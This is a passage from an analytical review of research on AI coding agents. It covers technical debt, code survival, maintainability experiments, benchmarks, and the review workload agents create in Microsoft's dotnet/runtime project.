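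*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied much the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, such as Codex and Devin. The researchers counted a project as an adopter if it had at least ten agent pull requests, and dated adoption to the month of the first. Most of these projects adopted agents between April and June 2025, and the researchers estimated the effects for up to six months after adoption. They separately analysed projects with and without signs of an AI code editor before the agent arrived.

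| | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted | 806 | 401 | 167 |
| Comparison projects | 1,380 | 606 | 92 |
| Lines of code added | 3 to 5 times as many in the first month, no gain after two months | +77% | +1% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +17% |
| Complexity | +41% | +35% | +35% |

In projects without an earlier AI editor, agents raised commits by 36% on average. In projects that already had one, the average rise was only 4%, which could easily be chance, and by the sixth month commits were about 24% below the expected level. Yet code complexity rose by about 35% in both groups. If these results are right, a company that adds agents to existing AI tools may take on most of the technical debt while gaining little of the extra output.

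The results are least certain for projects that used an AI editor before adopting agents. Their standard errors imply 95% intervals of 11% to 65% for the rise in complexity and −3% to +42% for the change in warnings. Complexity in these projects was also unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, and agents can't have caused that. Agarwal and colleagues consider such early differences too isolated to undermine the comparison, but the differences are still a reason to rely more on the results for the larger group.

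Growth in the amount of code doesn't seem to explain the whole increase in warnings and complexity, though more code usually brings more of both even if its quality stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines in each project, and He and colleagues still found a rise in complexity after allowing for how fast the projects were growing.

He et al. also found that projects with more warnings and complexity later produced code more slowly. They suggest that technical debt built up during the fast first months and helped to end the gains. But two months is very quick for debt to erase a three- to fivefold gain. Even in Shore's scenario of doubled output and doubled upkeep, the gain lasts about five months.

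Some of the gain probably faded simply because people tend to adopt tools at busy times, as they did in the GitHub study of 100,000 developers. Some teams may also have stopped using Cursor, which a configuration file wouldn't show.

The sample also limits what a large company can conclude. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and a small team may skip the reviews that would catch needlessly complicated code. Many of the projects adopted Cursor before its agent features came out in November 2024. The results were similar for projects that adopted it before and after that date, but the models have improved a great deal since.

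Nobody has established that upkeep rises in proportion to complexity, and some of the complexity may be in code that no one will ever need to change. If upkeep did rise in proportion, a 41% rise in complexity would add 410 hours of upkeep over five years in the example at the start, slightly more than the 400 hours saved. A 35% rise would leave a net saving of 50 hours after five years but a net loss of 300 hours after ten.

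Code complexity may matter less if agents do the maintenance. The people Shore talks to widely agree that heavy use of AI produces code that humans struggle to understand. They disagree about whether this is a problem, and he has found little evidence on either side.

### Why the studies disagree

Sawada and colleagues found fewer repairs in agent-written files, while the studies of adoption found more technical debt in whole projects. Both can be true, because a project might gain 40% more files, each of which receives slightly fewer edits than usual, and still become harder to understand as a whole. Warnings and complexity also predict future work, whereas commits record work already done.

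Even studies that try to measure the same thing can disagree. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined how long code lasts before someone modifies it. They analyzed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects 88 times, each time with a different combination of reasonable methodological choices.

One of those choices is whether to count lines or pull requests. Suppose an agent makes ten pull requests. Nine add 100 lines each, which nobody touches again, and one adds 10,000 lines, which someone rewrites a week later. That rewrite affects 92% of the agent's lines but only 10% of its pull requests.

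The results also depend on how researchers calculate uncertainty. If an analysis treats every line as independent, a commit that replaces 5,000 lines counts as 5,000 pieces of evidence, even though it was one decision. In 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines this way, people modified code by Devin, an agent that works largely unattended, sooner than human code. After Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines in the same project being related, only 3 of the 22 showed this difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within the same project, they found no difference.

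The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code lasted longer than human-written code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. This fits Sawada and colleagues' finding of fewer changes, but it is ambiguous in the same way, because code that people are afraid to change also lasts a long time.

Results also depend on how long a study tracks the code. Popescu and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues review, tracked code for at most three weeks and found that human-written code survived longer than agent-written code. A study that short will pick up a mistake that a developer notices the day after a merge, but it will miss a library update that breaks the code a year later.

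### Measuring debugging effort

A project's commit history records what changed and when, but not how long anyone spent on it. Researchers usually start by counting bug-fixing commits, which they identify from commit messages.

The simplest way to identify repairs is to search descriptions of changes for words such as "fix" or "bug". This would count "fix spelling in the manual" as a repair but miss "handle invoices with no date". Rahman and colleagues checked several methods against 618 labels that people had assigned. They measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38. Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as well as two people agree with each other.

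The choice of method for classifying why code was changed can create a result by itself. According to the keyword rules, people modified Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, but neither the language models nor the human labels confirmed this.

It may also explain a disagreement over bug fixes. Xia and Miller tracked lines of code in 182 projects for a year and found that people modified agent code to fix defects at about 1.5 times the rate for human code, whereas Sawada and colleagues found the opposite. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified fixes. Sawada and colleagues' method has a precision of about 78%, so more than a fifth of the changes it labels as fixes may be mislabeled. This is a particular problem if agents and people word their commit messages differently.

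Researchers can also trace a bug to its source by looking up which earlier commit last touched the lines that the fix changed. This would be very useful for calculating a return, because it assigns each repair to the change that made it necessary. But the earlier commit may only have renamed a variable or adjusted the spacing, and if the bug was a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which comparing file versions differently changed the result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

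Even an accurate count of repairs wouldn't show how long they took. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, agent-written files needed 181 fixes and human-written files needed 284. If fixes to the agent-written files took 57% longer on average, total debugging time would be the same for both groups. That is plausible because the person making the repair often hasn't worked with the code before. Measuring the difference properly requires a controlled comparison that times people changing both kinds of code.

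The time between a bug report and its fix is easy to calculate but mostly reflects how urgent the bug is. A serious bug that takes two full days of work may be fixed within days of the report, while a ten-minute fix for a minor one may wait three months.

A company can measure maintenance better than outside researchers can because it can ask its own staff. It could combine Shore's rough tracking of working time with a note of which pull request caused each repair. After six months, it would have an estimate of repair hours for each agent-written and each human-written change. The estimate should include the hours spent reviewing repairs.

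### Uncertain authorship

All of these comparisons depend on knowing who wrote the code. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers often commits under its own account, but one that runs on a developer's computer may commit under the developer's name. Sawada and colleagues had to leave out Codex, one of the most active agents, because its name doesn't appear on its commits.

AIDev shows which pull requests came from agents, but people can add their own commits to those requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that the dataset mislabeled some pull requests and omitted others. They looked for traces such as branch names and the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", and classified everything without such a trace as human.

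Some code that researchers label as human-written is really agents' work, which usually makes agent and human code look more alike. Suppose agent-written files need two bug fixes on average and human-written files need four. If agents wrote 30% of the files labeled as human-written, that group will average 3.4 fixes, and the measured gap will shrink from 2 to 1.4.

The error can be worse if unlabeled agent code differs from labeled agent code. Developers who work closely with an agent may be more likely to commit the result under their own names. Labeled code would then come disproportionately from agents working unattended, and it might need more repair than agent code in general.

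Labels also affect the finding that people make 83% of the changes to agent-written files. If a developer asks an agent to fix a file and commits the fix personally, Sawada and colleagues count it as human work, so the true human share is probably lower. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the modifications, regardless of how they counted them or how long a period they covered, but they too had to rely on the names attached to commits.

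Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which changes come from agents. This is difficult across thousands of public projects but fairly easy within a company, which can set up its tools to label each commit automatically. The label should also show roughly how closely a person supervised the work, because the results for Copilot and Devin differ so much.

### A planned comparison on the same tasks

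*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way around the labelling problem. It is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods and hypotheses before the researchers have any results.

The researchers plan to start from more than 628,000 issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in 450 established open-source projects. They will use only issues that developers resolved before 2021, so that the human solutions are very unlikely to contain AI-written code. For each issue, they will restore the project to its state just before the fix and give an agent the issue's description. The agent won't have access to the real fix or the project's history. They will then use static-analysis tools to assess the maintainability of the agent's and the developers' solutions.

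In this design, people and agents get the same tasks, so developers can't keep the difficult work for themselves. Coppola and colleagues also want to see whether agents change the right part of the program and whether technical debt builds up faster over successive releases. They expect agents to do worse than people on debt. They have committed to their statistical tests in advance, so they will have less room to choose an analysis that confirms this expectation.

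The study won't measure hours of upkeep, since nobody will have to maintain the agents' versions. It will use three models that the researchers selected in March 2026 (GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5), and companies are already using newer ones. The models' training data may also include some of the human fixes, because the projects are public and some, such as the Linux kernel, are well known. If so, the agents' code could look more like the developers' than it would on new work.

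## Experiments on changing code that agents wrote

In real projects, agent-written and human-written files do different jobs, which may explain some of the difference in repairs that Sawada and colleagues found. An experiment can remove this problem by comparing the same change made to two versions of the same program. In most such experiments an agent makes the change, which is much cheaper than hiring people but doesn't measure how many hours people would need.

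### The same change to two versions

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduced a method called CodeThread. It builds on existing benchmarks, in which an agent gets a real bug report or feature request from a public project and the researchers run tests on its solution. CodeThread adds an earlier task:

1. The researchers empty the relevant functions in the project, leaving only their names and inputs.
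2. A language model describes what is missing, and an agent writes the functions again. The developers' original code serves as the comparison.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests for the old behaviour and still fails the tests for the later change.
4. An agent then makes the later change twice, once to the developers' version and once to the agent's.

Suppose one of the functions reads prices in dollars, and the later request is to support euros. The developers' version and the agent-written version both read dollars correctly. If an agent can add euros to the developers' version but not to the agent-written one, the agent-written version may have been harder to extend.

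Patel and colleagues tested four models on 1,377 tasks from 78 projects, with one run per version. Their main comparison covers only the 406 tasks where all four models had produced a usable version of the missing functions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model built on agent code instead of human code. The bottom row and most of the task counts were calculated from the published percentages.

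| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Overall, the models completed about 51% of the changes on human code and 46% on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did equally well on both. The FeatBench results mean little, because one task there changes the score by six points.

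The average drop was 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so some of these differences are luck. In 454 cases a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64.3% of those it was the human code. If authorship made no difference, the split should be close to even, so the overall result is unlikely to be chance. But in the other 35.7% the model succeeded only on the agent code, so a single failure on agent code is weak evidence about that code.

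The design may also put agents at a disadvantage. In a bug-fixing task, the developers' original contains the bug, and the researchers drop an agent's version if it doesn't, although that version may be the better code. Patel and colleagues think most such cases are incidental. Also, the tests for the later change come from a project that contained the developers' version, so an agent's version may fail them because of a harmless difference.

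### Input checks and complexity

To find out why agent code was harder to build on, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 of the cases where the two outcomes differed. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of the code changes the odds that only the human version led to success.

Four standard measures of complexity and size in the first author's code didn't predict the outcome. A change to input checks or error handling multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.83, which would raise a probability of 60% to about 73%. The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the multiplier of 1.15 to 2.92.

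Such a change can be very small. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error if a value is missing, while the agent's function carries on with an empty value. The original tests pass either way, but code that someone adds later may rely on the error. A reviewer could easily miss the difference, and it doesn't show up in a complexity score.

This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had another model examine failures on agent code, and it traced 20.6% of them to a changed check or error that was still there. Most of the other failures have no known cause.

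The complexity result suggests that the 35–41% rise in complexity that studies found after projects adopted AI tools may not make later changes harder. But the agents in CodeThread rewrote only three or four functions per task on average, which may be too few for complexity to matter. By contrast, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared closely matched versions of the same code, and the qualities that make code easier for people to maintain appeared to help agents too. Its researchers leave open whether the benefit grows as a project develops.

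### Newer agents and unnoticed mistakes

The models tested in CodeThread are now far behind the best. They completed 39% to 46% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks on human code, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that leading models solve about 99% of the tasks in a cleaned-up version of that benchmark. Some of the rise comes from repairs to the tests, but most of these later changes would probably now be too easy to reveal a gap between human code and agent code.

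Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, repeated the comparison with newer models and longer histories. At Amazon, they built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. In one experiment, an agent attempted the next request in a chain on two versions of the project. The project's developers had written one version, and an agent had written the other, retrying each earlier request until its code passed hidden tests.

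The difference was much smaller than in CodeThread. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 points lower than on human code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged about 1 point lower. But success on human code was around 94%, which left little room for a large gap. A 1-point drop means 10 more failures per 1,000 later changes, compared with about 55 at CodeThread's average.

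Unnoticed mistakes did far more damage. When an agent's code for one request failed the hidden tests and nobody told the agent, it failed the next request much more often, partly because hard requests tend to come together. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the agent started from the faulty code than when it started from the developers' code.

Agents working alone completed 51% of the full chains on average, compared with 95% of single requests. If each of the 20 requests in a chain had an independent 5% chance of failure, only 36% of chains would have no failures. The actual rate was higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.

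Cuadron and Gupta recovered some of the loss by telling the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and letting it try one repair. This raised the share of completed chains to 59%, and successfully repaired code was as good to build on as code that had never been wrong. However, the repair rounds broke more existing tests. The results suggest that, for a company, checking each change before building on it may matter more than who wrote it.

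### People extending code written with AI

In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), people made the later changes. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran from October 2024 to January 2025. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

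In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI. The researchers estimated a speed-up of 55.9% for people who habitually used AI. These figures are less reliable than those from the second phase, because the researchers assigned people to use AI partly based on whether they already preferred it.

The second phase showed no significant difference in the time people took to extend the programs or in the quality of the resulting code. If that result holds more widely, the time saved at the start is not lost when the next developer changes the code.

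But the experiment could easily have missed a costly difference. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of completion times were half the average, that would be a 33% increase in time. In the break-even example for maintenance, a 20% increase was enough to cancel the original saving over ten years.

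The times were also imprecise. Nearly half of all participants had interrupted their work, so the researchers asked for time estimates to the nearest half hour and used 67 of these instead of the recorded times. They also dropped 11 values above 16 hours as unreasonable. Random assignment should keep such errors from favouring either group, but the errors make a real difference harder to detect.

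The programs came from people using autocomplete and chat, before coding agents were common. The researchers used only programs that met the acceptance tests in the second phase, so the experiment excluded failures that those tests could catch. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code. In a company, the developer who wrote a feature by hand often maintains it and already knows how it works. Someone who delegated the same feature to an agent may have to learn the code first, and this experiment couldn't measure the effect of that difference.

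### Longer chains of changes

A two-step experiment can't show whether small problems accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. For each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch, then extends its own code at each later stage in a new conversation. In one problem, it writes a search tool for Python code, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. If the first version assumes that all code is Python, the later stages require a lot of rewriting.

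Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. Each stage's tests include those from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. When only the tests for the new stage were counted, the best result was 28.1% of stages.

The researchers also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function a weight:

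weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of different paths through a function. Erosion is the share of the total weight of all functions that comes from those with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function weighs 160, as do the ten small ones combined, so erosion is 50%.

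Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 public Python projects. The comparison is imperfect because the agents wrote small new tools, while many of the public projects were large and mature. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. This increase measures upkeep more closely than erosion does, although harder requests may have caused some of it.

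Telling the models to avoid sloppy code reduced erosion, but with GPT-5.5 it also lowered the share of fully correct stages from 14.8% to 9.2%. Automatic feedback worked better in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), which tested four newer models on 35 of the problems. Whenever an agent changed the code, a program listed the functions it had just edited that were too complex and prompted the agent to simplify them. This feedback reduced erosion almost to zero. With GPT-6 Luna, for example, erosion was 0.004, compared with 0.696 when the agent got a reminder that contained no measurements.

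The feedback had no clear effect on correctness. With complexity and test-coverage feedback combined, the final programs' average pass rate on hidden tests changed by −1.7 percentage points (interval −3.6 to +0.1). Chapados and colleagues describe these pass rates as close to the maximum, but the rates are based on individual tests, so they aren't comparable with the 14.8%. For three of the models, most of the fall in erosion disappeared when the researchers merged helper functions used only once back into the functions that called them. The agents may have improved their erosion scores partly by splitting long functions into such helpers.

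SWE-CI, from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, starts with existing human-written projects. Its original 100 tasks each cover an average of 233 days of real development. One agent studies the tests that fail on the current code and writes up to five requirements, and another agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds or until the code passes all the tests of the later version. After each round, the researchers measure progress:

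progress = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) / (tests passed by the later version − tests passed at the start)

If the project starts with 50 passing tests and the later version passes 100, an agent whose code passes 80 has made 60% progress. If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, the score is negative. The final score averages progress over all the rounds and can give later rounds more weight, so an agent that makes quick gains but then gets stuck scores lower than one that keeps improving.

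Most of the 20 models broke a previously working test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. These rates may overstate how often agents break tests in ordinary use, because the instructions forbade the agents to run tests. Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones, so results from early 2026 probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

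### Measuring upkeep in human hours

Both SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI measure what agents can do without people, so neither shows how many hours a company would spend on maintenance. To measure that directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to change agent-written or human-written versions of the same programs, without telling them who wrote the code, and time their work. Some participants should use agents for the maintenance and others should work by hand, since agent-written code might be slow to change by hand but quick to change with an agent.

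The starting code should be whatever a real team would have merged after its normal tests and review. CodeThread and the study by Borg and colleagues both excluded code that failed their tests, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out some faults that teams would find later. If unnoticed mistakes cause most of the trouble, as the Amazon results suggest, the experiment needs to include some and measure how long people take to find and fix them.

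Participants should also make several changes over a few months. This would show whether the work gets harder, and whether people who wrote the first version by hand have an advantage over those who delegated it to an agent. Software could record participants' active hours so that they don't have to remember them. Time when an agent runs alone should count only if the person is waiting for it.

The number of participants depends on how much their times vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the total needed is roughly:

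participants = 31.4 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the times. If s is 50% of the average time, detecting a 20% increase requires about 196 people, and detecting a 10% increase requires about 785. If each change takes a day, the smaller experiment costs about $138,000 at $88 an hour, the rate in Google's sample calculation.

Comparing each person with themselves, as in METR's trials, costs less. Each participant changes one agent-written program and a different human-written one. If a person's two times have a correlation of 0.5, about 49 people are enough to detect the 20% increase, at a cost of about $69,000. The programs should be similarly difficult, and which of them is agent-written should vary between participants. The experiment also needs many original authors and programs, or it may only show that one program was badly written.

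Patel and colleagues suggest having people make the later changes in a small selection of their tasks. A company could do the same with functions that its own developers wrote and later changed. It could have an agent rewrite the original functions, then time developers who don't know the code as they make the later changes to either the original or the agent's version. This would cover only one later change per function, but it would measure how many hours the changes take on the kind of software the company maintains.

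## Review work and workload in Microsoft's .NET project

Agent-written code takes developers' time before the merge as well as after it. Someone has to write the instructions, read the result and correct it, which can use up much of the time the agent saves. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Stephen Toub, describes this work in unusual detail for dotnet/runtime, the core of the .NET software platform. Toub also led the rewrite of GitHub's Copilot runtime.

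Between May 19, 2025 and March 22, 2026, GitHub's cloud agent opened 878 pull requests in the project, all at the request of human maintainers. By the end of the period, 535 had been merged, 253 had been closed without merging and 90 were still open. Of the pull requests that had been merged or closed, 67.9% were merged, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% for outside contributors.

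### Why the merge rates aren't comparable

Toub warns against comparing these rates, because people chose which tasks to give the agent. They mostly gave it small, well-defined jobs and kept those that needed more judgment for themselves. That alone should make the agent look better than it would if it did the same tasks as people.

Other choices make the agent look worse. Trying an idea with an agent takes little of a person's time, so maintainers used it for experiments they might otherwise have skipped. In one case, the agent wrote hundreds of lines for a new way of searching text. Tests showed that the change wasn't worthwhile, and the pull request was closed. That pull request counts as a failure, although the agent saved someone hours of work. A person who ran the same experiment by hand might never have opened a pull request.

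Toub had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason. It judged that the agent had taken the wrong approach in 41 of them, about 5% of all pull requests merged or closed. The largest group was 112 drafts that nobody reviewed and that closed automatically after 30 days of inactivity. Without those drafts, the agent's merge rate would be 79%, about the same as for outside contributors.

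Toub blames the unread drafts on how people managed the backlog, not on the agent, which may be fair. The cause makes little difference to the return, since the company paid for the tokens and got nothing either way. If the drafts went unread because reviewers were short of time, most additional drafts would go unread too.

### Results by task and over time

| Type of task | Agent pull requests | Merge rate |
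|---|---|---|
| Removing old code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The agent did best when the request left little to interpret. For example, it removed obsolete settings from 112 files, which would have taken Toub a couple of tedious hours. It could write a complicated optimisation from exact instructions, but it was poor at judging whether a change made the program faster.

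The merge rate rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in early 2026. At first, a firewall stopped the agent from downloading the packages it needed, so it couldn't build the code or test its changes. The rate was 38% before the team began fixing this and writing instructions for the agent, and 69% afterwards.

Toub concludes that preparation matters more than the model. The fixes must have helped, but the 38% comes from at most 24 pull requests. The 69% also covers months in which the models improved and staff learned which tasks to assign, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from preparation. A company should also count the hours spent on preparation as part of its investment.

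### Review and correction

The agent's merged pull requests had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's. About 24% of the agent's had more than 20 comments, compared with 15% of people's. Chen and Stratton also found that reviews had more comments after firms adopted agents.

The comment counts include automated messages and the agent's own replies. Microsoft reports an average of 16.5 comments per merged agent pull request, and its breakdown implies that people wrote about 9.5 of them. Comment counts are also a poor measure of the time reviewers spend. A comment that tells the system to rerun some tests takes seconds to type, while a reviewer may spend an hour reading a change and approve it without commenting.

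Of the human comments, 45% suggested specific edits and fewer than 2% questioned the overall approach. But this analysis covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out most of the cases where the approach was wrong.

People often corrected the agent's code themselves, adding commits to 52% of its merged pull requests. By comparison, 10% of people's merged pull requests had commits from someone other than the author. But 30% of the agent's merged pull requests needed no further commits after the first human comment.

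The merge rate was 86% for agent pull requests with human commits and 55% for those without. People probably put their effort into changes they already wanted, so the difference doesn't show that adding human commits to more pull requests would raise the merge rate.

Maintainers later reverted (undid) 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 other merged changes (0.8%), so there is no sign that reviewers let serious faults through more often in the agent's changes. But developers deal with most faults by adding a fix, which doesn't count as a revert.

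Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human feedback on the agent's work, though they had also requested about 28% of its pull requests. The number of reviewers rose from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026, which spread the work more widely.

On a flight in January 2026, Toub used his phone to have the agent open nine pull requests. He estimates that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of his time, while he was also watching a movie, created five to nine hours of work for his team. Three were still open a week later, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them. Seven of the nine were eventually merged.

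Toub thinks the only sustainable answer is to use AI to speed up review. An AI reviewer already comments on every pull request in the project, and he finds that it catches real problems. In one case the agent also started speed tests on two kinds of computer and analysed the results, saving a person the work. He gives no figures for how much reviewer time is saved overall, and people still have to read the automated comments.

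The review burden also depends on the project. In 2025, Microsoft started a C# toolkit for connecting AI models to other software and used the same agent on it. Agent pull requests there drew about 0.4 review comments per 100 lines, compared with 3.7 in dotnet/runtime, which has decades of history and runs on many platforms. A company that measured its review costs on a new project could therefore badly underestimate the costs on an old one.

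### Measuring the parts of the workload

Comments and commits cover only some of the work an agent creates. A company that wants to know the full cost could record the rest separately.

| Part of the workload | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Time spent on the first request and all later prompts | One set of shared instructions can serve many tasks |
| Waiting | Time when an agent runs and its user has nothing else to do | The agent's total running time, which includes time its user spends on other work |
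| Reviewing | Active hours of everyone who reads the change | Days until the merge, when nobody may be reading it |
| Correcting | Hours spent repairing the agent's code by hand | The number of commits, which vary in size |
| Switching | Different changes a person works on each day, and tasks they restart | Some switches are easy, such as approving a small fix |
| Work outside normal hours | Share of prompts and reviews on evenings and weekends | Time zones and flexible schedules |

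An agent can need several rounds of instructions. Toub describes a request for tests that would run as close to 100% of a library's code as possible. The agent's first attempt reached 71.8%. Four more prompts, including one to continue until it reached 90%, raised coverage only to 75.1%.

The Carnegie Mellon trial of OpenHands and Copilot shows why waiting time should be measured separately. RDEL reports that developers who completed a task correctly spent 12.5 minutes of active time with OpenHands and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Total time, including the agent's unattended work, was about 28 minutes with either tool. OpenHands freed up time only for developers who had something useful to do during the other 15 minutes, and one participant described "just kind of sitting there".

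Three-quarters of the participants agreed that the agent reduced their mental load. However, 55% disagreed that they understood its output better than Copilot's, and 60% still preferred Copilot for everyday work. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), the paper on this trial, cautions against immediately adopting the agents of the time, citing limitations in the user experience.

Developers often run other agents while they wait, so they switch between tasks more. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports that the number of pull requests each developer deals with in a day is up 67.4% and the number of tasks people had to restart is up 13.8%. These figures show that work has become more fragmented, but they don't measure whether people find it more tiring.

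In dotnet/runtime, 144 of the agent's pull requests (16%) began on a weekend. As many as 22 of those may have come from one Saturday in October 2025, when Toub assigned more than 20 tasks from his phone during a children's birthday party and had reviewed the results by evening. Microsoft gives no weekend figures for human pull requests or for earlier years, so it is unclear whether agents increased weekend work.

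### A week with fewer coding hours

This invented example shows how an agent can greatly reduce a developer's coding time without shortening the working week.

| Activity | Hours before the agent | Hours with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code by hand | 16 | 6 |
| Writing instructions | 0 | 3 |
| Waiting with nothing else to do | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewing code | 5 | 7 |
| Correcting the agent's code | 0 | 3 |
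| Getting back into a task after switching | 2 | 3 |
| Design, meetings and support | 17 | 17 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

Coding by hand falls by 10 hours, or 63%, but all 10 hours move to other tasks. A survey that covered only coding would show a large saving even though the developer still works 40 hours. The change may be worthwhile if the developer produces more in those hours or finds the new work less tedious.

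From May to September 2025, Toub was responsible for about 16 pull requests a month in dotnet/runtime, and the agent wrote 19% of them. From October to March, he was responsible for about 35 a month, and the agent wrote 77%. He says he now spends minutes on triage and review where he used to spend hours writing fixes, and has more time for design and mentoring. But he didn't record his hours, so it's unclear whether he worked more or less overall.

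### Whether review shifts to core developers

In dotnet/runtime, only maintainers could ask the agent for pull requests. Open-source projects also receive code from newcomers, who may use AI to submit more than experienced developers have time to check.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this effect in open-source projects that Microsoft owns. GitHub Copilot had a limited release in June 2021 as an autocomplete tool that officially supported five programming languages. They compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, from a year before the release to a year after it. They also followed 1,699 contributors and classed the 25% with the most commits before the release as core developers.

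Relative to the comparison group, the researchers found:

| | Change after Copilot's release |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added per project | +17.7% |
| Pull requests per project | +4.3% |
| Rework, at the same number of pull requests | +2.4% |
| Commits by core developers | −19% |
| Pull requests reviewed by core developers | +6.5% |
| Commits by the least active quarter of contributors | +43.5% |

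This pattern is consistent with newcomers' extra code taking up experts' time, but review alone is unlikely to explain the drop in experts' commits. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core developer reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. At Toub's 30 to 60 minutes each, the extra reviews would take 5 to 10 hours, while 164 commits is about two months' work for these developers. Review could account for the drop if each one took far longer or involved a lot of work that the count misses.

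Part of the drop may have had nothing to do with Copilot. Xu and colleagues chose core developers because they had been very active, and people often do less in the year after a busy one. Comparing them with equally active developers in the other languages would correct for this, but the paper's equations have no separate term for how those developers' activity changed, so it isn't clear that the estimate fully corrects for it.

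The evidence on rework is also limited. Xu and colleagues counted the commits that people added to a pull request after submitting it. The number rose by about 0.4% to 4.5% (95% interval), so the effect is probably real but small. They measured rework for whole projects, not by person, and a pull request's author often makes the requested changes. The study therefore gives some evidence that review shifted to core developers, but it doesn't show that rework did.

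### Friction, burnout and the pace of work

In its 2025 survey, DORA found no relationship between AI adoption and either friction (how much obstacles hinder someone's work) or burnout, though one might expect both to fall if AI takes over routine work. People with higher adoption scores reported spending more of their time on work they considered valuable, a reversal of the 2024 result.

DORA suggests that AI may move friction instead of removing it, because people spend less time on manual work and more time checking results. Burnout depends heavily on leadership and workplace culture, and some organisations have responded to AI by expecting more work. One person DORA interviewed said deadlines had become shorter because stakeholders wanted more done faster.

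These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. An average close to zero could also result from burnout improving for some people and worsening for others. Most respondents had never used an agent mode, so the survey provides little evidence about the strain of supervising several agents.

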